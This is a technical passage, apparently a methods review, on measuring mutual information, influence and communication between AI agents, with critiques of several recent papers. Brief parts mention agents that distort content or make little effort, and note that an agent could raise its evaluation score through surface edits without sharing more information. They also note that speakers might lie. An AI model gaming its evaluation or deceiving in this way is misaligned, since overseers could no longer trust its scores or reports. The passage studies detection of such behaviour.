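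Corrected estimates are often negative, and many researchers set these to zero because mutual information cannot be negative, which brings back part of the bias. For a 2-by-2 table with no true dependence, about 68% of Miller–Madow estimates are negative, and setting them to zero restores 48% of the original bias. Averaging over hundreds of pairs of agents will then show a small positive "influence" even if there is none. Averages should therefore include the negative estimates.

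Estimates of channel capacity have an additional bias because capacity is the maximum mutual information over all weightings of the conditions, and maximizing gives more weight to conditions whose results were extreme by chance. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation in 20% of runs whatever the prompt, and a researcher tries 20 prompts ten times each. With equal weights, the bias of mutual information is about 0.07 bits. But in about 43% of such experiments, the agent will never ask under at least one prompt and will ask at least five times out of ten under another. The estimated capacity is then at least 0.322 bits, the capacity for an agent that asks in 0% of runs under one prompt and 50% under another, although the true capacity is zero.

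Researchers can avoid this by choosing the mix of prompts with half the runs and estimating mutual information from the other half, or by repeating the whole maximization on each set of shuffled data. The same precautions apply when a researcher tries several ways of coding behavior and reports the one that gives the highest value.

### How many runs to plan

A researcher can work out the number of runs before starting:

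1. Choose behavioral rates that would matter if they were true, and calculate their mutual information, I, in nats. (Multiply bits by 0.693.)
2. To keep the bias below a fraction f of that value, plan at least (r−1)(c−1) / (2fI) runs.
3. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, plan at least λ / (2I) runs. The value of λ depends on (r−1)(c−1). It is 7.85 for 1, 9.63 for 2, 11.9 for 4 and about 37 for 81.
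4. To find the precision, simulate the experiment 1,000 times with the chosen rates and take the standard deviation of the estimates.
5. Use the largest of these numbers, and count independent sessions rather than turns.

The table applies steps 2 and 3 to two cases, with f set to one tenth.

| Goal | Rates of 10% and 30% (0.047 bits) | 10-by-10 table (0.1 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias at most a tenth of the true value | 155 runs | 5,850 runs |
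| 80% chance of detecting dependence | 122 runs | 270 runs |

With 270 runs in a 10-by-10 table, each cell has fewer than three runs on average, so the researcher should test significance by shuffling.

Precision is usually the most demanding requirement. For the agent with rates of 10% and 30%, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.35/√N bits. With 155 runs, that is 0.028 bits, more than half the true value. Reducing it to a quarter of the true value takes about 920 runs. With 150 runs, researchers could therefore reasonably report that the condition affects this agent, but not that it affects this agent more than one whose estimate is 0.03 bits.

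Rare behaviors need a separate calculation because the chi-square approximation fails. Suppose an agent deletes files in 2% of runs under B and never under A, with equal numbers of runs. If the condition made no difference, six deletions would all fall under the same condition about 3% of the time, and five would do so about 6% of the time. A result significant at the 5% level therefore requires at least six deletions under B. With 400 runs under each condition, the expected number is eight, and the chance of getting at least six is about 80%.

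## Estimating information in text: ceilings and substitutes

Estimating information by counting outcomes works only if the outcomes repeat, and documents and their summaries almost never do. When none repeat, the plug-in estimate depends only on the sample size, as it does for transcripts that all differ. With 20 documents and one summary of each, the estimate is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, even if the researcher pairs every summary with the wrong document.

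### Model probabilities and trained critics

One alternative uses a language model's own probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole text. The cross-entropy is the average of −log q(z), where q(z) is the model's probability for text z. It is never below the true entropy, and equals it only if the model's probabilities are correct. The difference-of-entropies estimate is the cross-entropy of the summaries alone minus their cross-entropy given the documents.

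Both cross-entropies overestimate the entropy of the summaries, so the estimate based on their difference can be too high or too low. If the overestimate is 60 bits without the documents and 40 bits with them, the estimate is 20 bits too high. If the two errors are swapped, it is 20 bits too low.

The other common method trains a neural network, called a critic, to give real pairs a higher score T than shuffled pairs. For any critic whose scores are bounded,

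I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

where E is an average over all real or all shuffled pairs. A better critic brings the right-hand side closer to the mutual information. The last term causes trouble because it averages an exponential. A few very rare shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate that average, and a sample of N pairs will often contain none of them. InfoNCE, a popular variant, asks the critic to pick the real partner out of K candidates, and it can never return more than ln K.

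### A limit on guarantees

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that the difficulty also affects methods that don't use critics. Suppose a method takes N independent pairs and returns a number B that, whatever the distribution, is at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, B is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%.

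The proof starts with any distribution over a very large number of outcomes and constructs a second one, which keeps the most common outcomes as they are and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones. The second distribution has on the order of N² outcomes, where N is the sample size, so its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and its mutual information can't be higher. A sample of N will probably contain no rare outcome twice under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. A method that must not overestimate the information in the second distribution therefore has to return a low number for the original too.

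With 1,000 pairs, the limit is 18.8 nats. Certifying 120 bits would take about 10¹⁷ pairs.

The theorem restricts only lower bounds that must hold for every distribution. It does not rule out accurate estimates without a guarantee, or guarantees that rest on an assumption about the data. McAllester and Stratos recommend the difference of entropies, which guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound. On artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, while six critic-based estimates ranged from 4.9 to 62.0. The lowest, from InfoNCE, had reached its ceiling of ln 128.

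On text, the method gave an estimate of 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs. The shuffled result is good evidence that the method does not find dependence where there is none, but weaker evidence that 120 bits is accurate. The articles averaged about 300 words, so if a model needed 6 bits a word, each cross-entropy would be about 1,800 bits, and a 1% error in one of the two would change the estimate by about 18 bits.

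### Summaries as a noisy channel

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a small "compressor" model summarizes a long document and a larger model answers a question from the summary. When an answer is wrong, designers want to know whether the summary or the larger model caused the error. The paper treats the compressor as a noisy channel from document X to summary Z, and scores summaries by the mutual information between X and Z, without reference to any task.

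They start from

I(X;Z) = E[ln p(z|x) − ln p(z)]

The compressor provides p(z|x). The overall probability p(z) is an average of p(z|x) over all possible documents, which nobody can compute, so they average over the N documents in the experiment:

Î = average over all summaries of { ln p(z|xᵢ) − ln [(1/N) Σₗ p(z|xₗ)] }

Here xᵢ is the document that the summary came from. It is also one of the N documents in the sum, so the term in square brackets is at least p(z|xᵢ)/N, and the estimate cannot exceed ln N.

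The samples from LongHealth (patient records), FinanceBench (financial reports) and QASPER (scientific papers) each have 20 documents with 20 summaries per document, so the ceiling is ln 20, or 3.0 nats (4.3 bits). For the samples of 100 web pages from FineWeb and 100 simulated users from WildChat, the ceiling would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

#### What saturation shows

The formula is easier to interpret in another form. Let w be the probability that a reader would give to the right document after seeing the summary, if all N were equally likely beforehand. Then

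Î = ln N + average of ln w

The estimate measures how well a summary identifies its source among 20 candidate documents. It is 2.30 nats if w is always 50%, 2.89 if w is always 90%, and 2.99 if w is always 99%.

He and colleagues report that mutual information "saturates" for the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors on LongHealth, and already at 3 billion parameters on FinanceBench. At that point the summaries identify their documents almost perfectly, but they may still omit most of the content. A LongHealth record has more than 5,000 words, and one distinctive sentence could be enough to pick it out of 20.

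In one example from their error analysis, the question was which heart procedure a patient had in May 1995, but the summary described a urinary operation in March 2020, with admission and discharge dates and drug names. The summary was useless for answering the question, but those details would almost certainly identify the record.

The choice of candidates matters as much as their number. Twenty patients with different diseases are easy to tell apart, and He and colleagues note that saturation occurs mainly when the documents vary widely. A researcher who wants to know whether summaries preserve drug allergies could pair each record with a copy that differs only in the allergy. The ceiling would be 1 bit, but a summary could reach it only by preserving the allergy.

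He and colleagues describe their estimate as I(X;Z|Q), the information about the document given the question. If a question names the patient, it already determines which of the 20 records is relevant, so the true conditional mutual information is zero. The estimator avoids this result by treating all 20 records as equally likely for every question. That comparison is sensible, but it reflects the researchers' choice rather than the data.

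#### How far "unbiased" holds

He and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, which is correct for a narrow target. If the 20 documents are fixed and the probabilities come from the model that wrote the summaries, the average estimate equals the information a summary carries about which of the 20 documents it came from.

It is not correct for documents in general. The logarithm of an average over a few documents is biased low, which pushes the estimate up. Including the source document in its own average pushes the estimate down by at least as much, so the overall bias is downward. Leaving the source document out would bias the estimate upward. With documents this different, that estimate could easily exceed 100 nats, so 20 documents do little to narrow down the true value.

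He et al. took two practical steps that move the estimate further from the formula. First, they set negative values to zero, which raises the average for weak compressors. Second, they mostly took probabilities from a separate "proxy" model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, because they found that models with 1 to 3 billion could give high probabilities to nonsense. A proxy that gets the probabilities wrong lowers the estimate on average, so the score depends partly on how well the proxy can trace a summary to its source.

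They used a Qwen proxy for Llama compressors and a Llama proxy for Qwen and Gemma compressors. When they compared three proxies, switching proxies moved each curve up or down without changing its shape. This is reassuring for comparisons between sizes in the same family, but part of the gap between families could come from the different proxies.

#### The 5.5-fold gain

According to the abstract, a Qwen-2.5 compressor with 7 billion parameters conveys 5.5 times as many bits per token as its sibling with 1.5 billion, and its summaries are 4.6 times shorter. If both figures describe the same comparison, the information per summary rose by a factor of only 5.5/4.6, or about 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, shorter summaries account for about 90% of the gain. (The introduction gives "up to 5.4×" as a gain in mutual information itself, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract unless it refers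 to another comparison or to information per token.)

Once two compressors have reached the ceiling, bits per token ranks them by length alone, which a researcher can measure by counting tokens. A summary consisting only of the record's serial number would score higher than both. Brevity is still valuable in these systems, and the larger compressor also led to 1.6 times the accuracy.

#### Evidence in favor

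The best support for the mutual information estimate is its correlation of −0.84 on FineWeb with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answer from the summary. This is convergent evidence from a partly different method, but it would be stronger if the correlation also held among summaries by a single model, because larger compressors tend to do better on both measures for many reasons. He and colleagues also found the trend with model size in Qwen-3 compressors, where they used the compressors' own probabilities instead of a proxy.

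He and colleagues also told compressors to write three, six or nine sentences, and mutual information barely changed. They interpret this as robustness, but an estimator near its ceiling would give the same result if three sentences were enough to identify the document. Accuracy barely changed either, so the extra sentences may instead have contained nothing useful.

He et al. draw the ceiling as a dotted line in their figures and explain what it is, so readers can check which results are close to it. Its height is the natural logarithm of N, which suggests that the reported "bits" are nats. The ratios would be the same in either unit.

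### Total variation

Some researchers replace Shannon's quantity with one that is easier to estimate. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use total-variation mutual information:

I_TV(X;Y) = ½ Σ |p(x,y) − p(x)p(y)|

I_TV is 0 if the variables are independent and always below 1 if they have finitely many values. A critic that judges whether two texts came from the same source gives a lower bound on I_TV. If the critic recognizes 80% of the real pairs and rejects 70% of the shuffled ones, I_TV is at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. With the best possible critic, the bound equals I_TV.

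The two percentages are ordinary proportions, so the length of the texts doesn't matter. With 200 real and 200 shuffled pairs, the standard error of the 0.5 is about 0.04. Robertson and Koyejo extend the theorem of McAllester and Stratos and show that the limit on a guaranteed lower bound is ln(2kN²) for Shannon information but 1 − 1/(2kN²) for total variation, where k depends on the confidence level. They conclude that bounded measures keep better guarantees under attack, but a limit close to 1 only allows a high guaranteed value and doesn't show that an estimator will achieve one.

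A drawback of I_TV is that it doesn't measure information in bits. If two texts share one of n equally likely facts and nothing else, their Shannon mutual information is log₂ n bits, but I_TV is 1 − 1/n, which stays below 1 however large n is.

| Shared information | Total variation |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 2 bits | 0.75 |
| 10 bits | 0.999 |
| 100 bits | almost exactly 1 |

Under total variation, one shared bit scores 0.5 but two independent shared bits score only 0.75, so contributions from separate sources no longer add up. Neither the coding theorem nor Kelly's result about betting applies to it. Total variation also saturates, like the estimator with 20 documents, so it can show that two texts share a source but not how much information they share.

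#### Detecting manipulation

Robertson and Koyejo had about 30 differently prompted agents do the same tasks in ten domains of translation, summarization and peer review. Some worked faithfully, some changed only the style, and others distorted the content or made little effort. The August 2025 version of the paper reports how often a pair of faithful agents scored higher than a faithful agent paired with a problematic one (the AUC, where 0.5 is chance). The AUC for total variation was 0.70 to 0.77 in nine domains and 0.54 in peer review. The same language model scored between 0.49 and 0.68 when asked which output was better.

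That comparison is probably unfair to the judge, because Robertson and Koyejo averaged each pair's scores over both orders. If a judge consistently picks A over B, its two verdicts cancel, and every pair gets much the same score. When they scored individual agents instead, a judge with access to the source separated good-faith from problematic agents by more than half a standard deviation in nine of the ten domains. It did better than total variation on PubMed summaries and one translation set.

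They then altered the agents' summaries of Reddit posts in four ways, including swapping upper and lower case and adding padding. Effect size here is the gap between good-faith and problematic agents, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | AUC before | AUC after | Average change in effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.77 | 0.71–0.76 | −1.48 |
| Shannon information (difference of entropies) | 0.69 | 0.55–0.62 | −2.05 |
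| Generative peer prediction | 0.64 | 0.56–0.61 | −0.19 |
| Judge with source | 0.54 | 0.51–0.54 | −0.77 |

Total variation kept the highest AUC throughout. But generative peer prediction, an earlier method that also relies on log-probabilities, had by far the smallest drop in effect size of the three information-based measures. This does not fit the claim that bounded measures are more robust. The comparison with Shannon information also involved different language models, which may explain part of the gap.

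Total-variation scores rose under all four alterations, even though, by the data processing inequality, altering a text without going back to its source cannot increase the information it shares with another text. The inequality applies to the true quantity, but the scores are a language model's estimates of it, so an agent may be able to raise its score without increasing the shared information.

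#### Agreement between agents

Robertson (2026), in *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, applied total variation to agents' work. Fifty agents had to find out how long a journal takes to reach decisions, and 36 succeeded. Another agent read the 36 results and wrote 15 yes-or-no questions about them. Robertson computed the total variation between each pair of questions across the 36 agents. The average was 0.140, compared with 0.130 when the answers were shuffled. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0035), but about 93% of the score would appear even if the answers were independent.

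Robertson writes that the score measures shared information and not correctness, since agents that make the same mistake are informative about one another. It doesn't measure agreement either, because if all 36 agents had answered every question identically, no answer would vary and the score would be zero. The results are consistent with this, as the more uniform of the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.110, while the more variable Opus 4.5 scored 0.157. The useful finding was that 31 agents had counted from the third review and five from the first, which a simple table of methods would also have shown.

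### Code length as intelligence

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) measures whole agent systems by code length. A sender and a receiver share a language model, tools and a task description. The score is the average number of bits the sender must send for the receiver to reconstruct a target, such as a chess move or an answer. Qin and Zhang regard a shorter code as a sign of a more intelligent system and value a component by the bits it saves.

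Code length has two advantages. Anyone with a working decoder can check that the message is long enough, without estimating an unknown p(z). Code length also measures progress that barely changes the success rate. A system that raises the probability of the right answer from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ still almost never succeeds, but its code for that answer is 90 bits shorter.

The retrieval experiment is the most convincing. For 100 questions, a model needed an average of 24.5 bits to encode the answer without valid documents, 21.5 with irrelevant ones and 6.2 with relevant ones. The relevant documents shortened the encoding for every question. The 18.3-bit reduction is a difference-of-entropies estimate of how much information the documents provide about the answer, and it is not capped at log₂ 100 bits. An accurate name for it would be "how much the documents help this model predict the answer".

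The other experiments show why "intelligence" is not.

- **Reversed text.** A tool that reverses each line cut the code from 2.88 to 0.74 bits per byte, which saves about 2.2 million bits over the whole megabyte. The tool is trivial, and the saving mostly reflects how badly the model predicts text written backward.
- **Chess.** A list of legal moves cut the code from 9.8 to 6.5 bits per move. A typical position has 30 to 35 legal moves, so a program that treated them all as equally likely would need only about 5 bits. The combined system therefore predicts moves worse than the rules of chess do alone.
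- **Proteins.** Feedback from a checking program cut the code from 403 to 28 bits per sequence. When the system failed, it had to encode the original protein exactly, and the averages imply that this cost more than 1,000 bits each time. Failures fell from 32% to 2%, which accounts for nearly the whole saving. The 375 bits are mostly the change in success rate multiplied by the price that the protocol sets on failure.

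Code length measures only the message, not the information in the shared system. A receiver that had memorized Qin and Zhang's 100 test games could reconstruct any of them from 7 bits without being able to play. Qin and Zhang acknowledge that an agent's tools move information from the message into the shared system, and that results depend on the task, the standard of success and the computing budget. In their story experiment, letting the sender try 64 summaries instead of one cut the code from 292 to 128 bits with the same model, while stricter standards for an acceptable reconstruction made the code longer. Code length can therefore compare components within one fixed protocol, but a shorter code in another protocol is not evidence of a more capable system.

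### Newer estimators

Recent work has made critic-based estimates more reliable for numerical data. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested critics on pairs of 500 numbers generated from 10 hidden variables, with a true mutual information of 4 bits. The estimate on the training data rose past 4 bits with no sign of error. The estimate on held-out data rose, then collapsed as the critic began to memorize individual pairs. They recommend choosing the point in training where the held-out estimate peaks.

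They found that such estimates can be accurate even with few samples if a few hidden variables explain the dependence and the critic is flexible enough to find them. This does not contradict McAllester and Stratos, because it assumes that the data have this structure. Whether agents' transcripts have it is an open question, and researchers would have to check in each case.

*ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) removes the need to train a critic for each dataset. It uses one network, trained on many artificial distributions, to estimate mutual information directly from a new sample. On 40 test problems with known answers, its average error was 0.092 nats with 1,000 samples, compared with 0.195 for the best competing method. With 10,000 samples, the advantage almost disappeared (0.060 against 0.065).

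ALICE takes numbers as input, and its test problems had at most 100 dimensions. Its closest application to text used windows of four or six DNA bases, where it located a known genetic signal. To use it on documents, a researcher would first have to reduce each one to a short list of numbers. That step can only lose information, possibly including the information the researcher wants to measure.

Counting is still the better method for simple behavior. The agent with rates of 10% and 30% has a mutual information of 0.032 nats, about a third of ALICE's average error. With 1,000 runs, the plug-in estimate from counts has a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats.

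## Communication between agents: signaling, listening and influence

When agents choose from a short list of messages and actions, counting gives good estimates of mutual information, and the main difficulty is choosing which variables to relate. A researcher can compare an agent's messages with its own actions or with the other agent's actions, and call either result "communication". Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed why this choice matters in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They define positive signaling as a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does, and positive listening as a change in an agent's behavior in response to the messages it receives. Most of the measures they found in earlier work on agents that learn to communicate concerned signaling, and only one was meant for listening. They then trained agents that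 signaled even though their messages had almost no effect on their partners' behavior.

### Signals that no agent used

Two agents played a series of one-round games. In each game, both agents saw two payoff matrices, which gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions. They exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Messages could affect rewards only by changing what the other agent did. Depending on the version, each agent had 2, 4 or 8 actions and a vocabulary of 4, 6 or 10 messages.

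When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents learned habits and did not signal. Lowe and colleagues therefore drew new random payoffs every round, to give each agent more reason to want advance notice of the other's action. They measured signaling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. The table gives the results in nats.

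| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Each agent receives random messages instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| The layer that produces messages stays untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Messages and actions come from separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The values in the first row look like evidence of communication. With two actions, speaker consistency cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so 0.202 is 29% of the maximum. Agents that chose their messages at random scored only 0.001, 0.008 and 0.016. The first two scores are about what the bias formula predicts for 1,000 test games with no dependence between message and action. Two other measures, the entropy of the messages and how consistently one message stood for one concept, also differed from their values for random messages in the expected direction. In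 a plot of one pair's choices, one agent seemed to be clearly announcing its next action. But all this evidence came from the sender's side of the same games, so the agreement between the measures adds little.

The second row rules out communication as the cause. Agents in that row received only random messages during training, so none could gain by signaling, yet speaker consistency was about the same. Rewards were also about the same, at 1.42 per round with random messages and 1.43 with real ones in the two-action game.

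The network's design explains this. One set of layers processed the payoffs, and separate output layers turned the result into an action and a message. For the agent to choose well, the shared layers had to sort situations by the action it would take. Any message computed from those layers will therefore tend to vary with the action, even if the message layer has random weights.

This effect can be strong. Suppose one unit in the shared layers has the value +1 before action 1 and −1 before action 2, and an untrained message layer happens to give message A a weight of +1 on this unit and message B a weight of −1. Under the usual softmax rule, the agent sends A 88% of the time before action 1 and 12% of the time before action 2. If the two actions are equally common, speaker consistency is 0.47 bits (0.33 nats), although the agent has not been trained to send messages.

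Using separate networks removed most of the effect. Lowe and colleagues write that speaker consistency "completely disappears" in this case, which is slightly too strong because the value for four actions, 0.124, is still about 15 times the value for random messages.

The agents ignored messages that predicted their partner's action. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict that action with and without the message. Leaving out the message barely reduced accuracy, because the payoff matrices already contained the same information.

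They found the same pattern with a different learning algorithm and agents that remembered the last five rounds. They say this failure could occur wherever actions and messages share layers, which is a common design, but they don't claim that it is frequent. Agents built on language models are an extreme case of this design, since a single network normally produces both the message and the action.

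### How pooling games hides a listener

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced instantaneous coordination, the one measure meant to capture listening. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, calculated over all rounds pooled together. Lowe and colleagues pointed out that it can be zero even when an agent listens perfectly.

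Suppose a speaker goes left and right equally often and truthfully announces each move in advance. The payoffs reward the listener for going the same way in half the rounds and the opposite way in the other half. The listener always makes the best choice.

| Payoffs reward | Message | Listener's action | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Left | Left | 25% |
| Matching | Right | Right | 25% |
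| Differing | Left | Right | 25% |
| Differing | Right | Left | 25% |

Over all rounds, the listener goes left half the time after either message, so instantaneous coordination is 0. Within each kind of round, the message determines the action, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Averaging over the two kinds gives the conditional mutual information, I(message; action | payoffs), which is also 1 bit.

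Positive instantaneous coordination is not sufficient evidence of listening, although Lowe and colleagues still list it as such. Even in their own games, it can be positive when the listener ignores the message, because both agents see the same payoffs. Suppose going left is best for both agents in half the rounds and going right is best for both in the other half. Each agent can work out the best action from the payoff matrices and take it. If the speaker announces its choice and the listener ignores the message, instantaneous coordination is 1 bit and the conditional mutual information is 0.

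Conditioning on the payoffs corrects both errors but has limits. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution never repeat, so a researcher must group the games, for instance by which reply is best, before counting outcomes. A more basic problem appears in the last example, where the speaker always sends the same message in a given kind of round. The conditional mutual information would be 0 there even if the listener would have obeyed any message it received. Logged data can't show what the listener would have done after a message the speaker never sent.

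### Causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that changes the message, which they called the causal influence of communication. It requires access to the agents' action probabilities. The calculation has five steps:

1. Hold a situation fixed, including everything other than the message that could affect the listener.
2. For each message the speaker might send, find the listener's probability of each action.
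3. Average these probabilities, weighting each message by how likely the speaker is to send it in that situation.
4. For each message, calculate D, the departure of the listener's behavior after that message from the average in step 3. Then average D over the messages with the same weights.
5. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

For example, suppose the listener goes left 90% of the time after message A and 20% of the time after message B. If the speaker is equally likely to send either message, the listener goes left 55% of the time overall. D is 0.42 bits for A and 0.37 bits for B, so the influence in this situation is their average, 0.40 bits.

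The published averages for the trained agents were 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303 nats in games with two, four and eight actions. These are too high to be mutual information, since a listener with two actions has an entropy of at most 0.693 nats. Lowe and colleagues report the lowest possible values, for a listener that ignores every message, as 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of the numbers of messages (4, 6 and 10). The algorithm in the paper would give 0 for such a listener, so the calculation behind the results seems to have added a constant. Subtracting it leaves an influence of about 0.022 nats with two actions, 0.005 with four and almost nothing with eight. The value was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of the two-action games and nearly all of the eight-action games. The conclusion that the agents hardly listened therefore still holds.

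Jaques and colleagues had used nearly the same quantity to train agents. At each step, an agent received a bonus equal to D for the action or message it had chosen, summed over the other agents. Averaged over many steps, this bonus is the mutual information between the agent's choice and the others' next actions, given the situation. They stress that the situation must include the other agent's memory as well as what it currently sees, because otherwise an earlier event that affected both agents could look like influence.

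They tested the bonus in two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. In one experiment, the bonus applied only to messages, and the agents learned their actions from the games' own rewards. For most of training, these agents collected more apples than agents without the bonus. In one of the games, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone. In another experiment, which had no message channel, an agent trained for influence moved only when it was heading for an apple, so other agents could infer from its movement that an apple was nearby.

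The higher group rewards are good evidence that influence is a useful training signal, but the evidence that the messages produced coordination is weaker. Instantaneous coordination was high only at steps where influence was at or above its average, which were fewer than 10% of all steps. Those are the steps where the listener's action depends on the message, so a high value is partly guaranteed. Jaques and colleagues also reported the highest value for any pair of agents, which biases the result upward in the same way as maximizing over prompts.

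Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages must be helpful, because a listener that learns only from its own rewards will ignore messages that don't help it. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, they found that agents who were influenced more also earned more reward (correlations of .67 and .34 in the two games). This fits the argument, but settings that make agents learn better in general could raise both influence and reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker might gain by lying in one-off encounters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* points out that the influence bonus is the same whether or not the effect benefits anyone.

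### What a value for influence leaves open

Measured influence depends on how often the speaker sends each message. In the example above, a speaker that sends A 99% of the time has an influence of 0.019 bits, compared with 0.40 bits for one that sends A and B equally often. A speaker that always sends A has an influence of 0, although the listener would react strongly to B. A researcher who wants to know how far the listener could be manipulated should weight the messages equally or report the listener's behavior after each one.

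Testing a listener with messages the speaker never sends raises a different problem. The formal definition of positive listening compares the listener's behavior after a real message with its behavior after a string of zeros. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on zeros simply because it has never seen them. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) suggests counting how many alternative messages would have changed the listener's action. A listener that reacts only to the zeros scores 1 on this count, however large its reaction.

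Researchers cannot try every possible message when agents exchange text, so they have to choose a few substitutes. Small, targeted changes, such as the single line Vaid added to a record, are the easiest to interpret.

The basic version of the measure also covers only the listener's next action. If a message tells an agent to turn left at the third junction, the next action may not change. Lowe and colleagues suggest substituting a sample of messages and following the listener's behavior for longer, but they leave the details to later work.

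Influence does not require understanding either. In the example with matching and differing payoffs, a listener that always made the worst choice would have an influence score of 1 bit, the same as the perfect listener. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained ten pairs of agents to exchange information about their private states, then tested senders with listeners from other pairs, which had learned different codes. On average, messages made no difference to accuracy, and in 51 of the 90 combinations the listener did worse with messages than without. Those listeners were responding to the messages but misinterpreting them.

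A message can have a high causal influence on a listener without being communication in the sense of Lowe and colleagues, which also requires signaling. If a speaker sends the result of a coin toss and the listener acts on it, the influence is 1 bit, but the message carries no information about anything the speaker saw or did. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, therefore go too far when they treat a high causal influence as sufficient for positive listening "and thus communication". Even agents that both signal and listen may not share the concepts a researcher has in mind. In one study that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, agents that had learned to identify photographs for each other did almost as well with images of random noise, so their messages can't have been words for dogs or cars.

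### Transfer entropy

Researchers who have only a log of behavior often use transfer entropy instead:

T(X→Y) = I(Y now; X's past | Y's past)

Transfer entropy measures how much X's past improves a prediction of what Y does now, beyond what Y's own past provides. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use two short examples to argue against the interpretation its name suggests, that information moves from X to Y.

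In the first example, Y is 0 or 1, and X is a fresh coin toss at every step. Y changes if X was 1 at the previous step and stays the same if X was 0, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). In terms of agents, X sends "switch" or "stay" and Y obeys. X's past alone gives no information about Y's next action, and neither does Y's past alone. Together they determine it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. But if the researcher considers X's past first, the whole bit comes from Y's past. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from the two pasts combined and that transfer entropy wrongly attributes it to X.

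In the second example, two advisers each toss a coin, and a third agent acts on whether the results match. The transfer entropy from either adviser to the agent is 0, although the two together determine its action. Causation entropy, a variant that also conditions on the other adviser's past, is 1 bit for each adviser. These values sum to 2 bits, but the action's entropy is only 1 bit.

These examples weaken the case for calling the measure "transfer" more than the case for calling it "influence". In the first, changing X's message always changes Y's action, so 1 bit is a reasonable score for influence, and the causal influence of communication would have the same value. The second matters more in practice, because a researcher who checks agents in pairs would find no connection. Causal influence avoids this error by holding the other adviser's message fixed, but it also gives each adviser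 1 bit, so researchers shouldn't add up influence scores from several senders.

Conditioning can also hide a source's influence. If two advisers always send the same warning, each has a causation entropy of 0, because the other's message already contains everything it could add. James and colleagues attribute both effects to conditioning, which removes information that two sources share and adds information that exists only in their combination. Intrinsic transfer entropy, a later proposal, leaves out the combined information. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) calculates both versions and treats any difference between them as a sign of combined effects.

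A common cause is probably the bigger danger in research on agents. Suppose a random signal reaches X immediately and Y one step later, and each agent copies it. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, even though X has no effect on Y. Conditioning on the signal would fix this, but only if the researcher knew about it and recorded it. Blocking or changing X's messages would expose the error even if the researcher didn't know about the signal.

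### Whether practice has changed

Some later studies report signaling and listening separately. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate over Imperfect Channels*, Weil, Ekinci and colleagues (2023) gave each of four agents a quarter of a handwritten digit and let them exchange messages before guessing the digit. They varied the channel's size, and messages that collided were lost.

| Channel size | Signaling | Listening | Correct guesses |
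|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.66 | 0.26 | 97% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 90% |

As the channel shrank from unlimited to 8, signaling rose while listening and accuracy fell. A researcher who measured only signaling would have concluded that the agents were communicating more. Part of the rise may come from normalization. Weil and colleagues divide the mutual information between messages and actions by the smaller of their entropies, and agents with smaller channels sent shorter messages. A one-bit message that carries 0.9 bits about the sender's guess can score 0.9, while a four-bit message that carries 2 bits scores only about 0.6.

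Their listening score is the share of cases in which an agent's first guess was wrong and it corrected the guess after receiving messages. This behavioral rate is easy to interpret, but it measures only helpful listening because it leaves out messages that misled an agent. They also found that agents could share information through message length when every message had blank content. An experiment that swapped the content but kept the length would miss this.

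*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) repeats the original mistake in training agents to cope with unreliable links. It adds the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action to the reward when the message arrives intact, and subtracts it when the message is damaged. The paper treats this quantity as the "behavioral impact" of the message, but does not condition on what the receiver observes, so it is the same measure as instantaneous coordination. The perfect listener in the matching and differing game would earn no bonus for using its messages, while two agents that ignored each other and followed the same cues would earn the full bonus.

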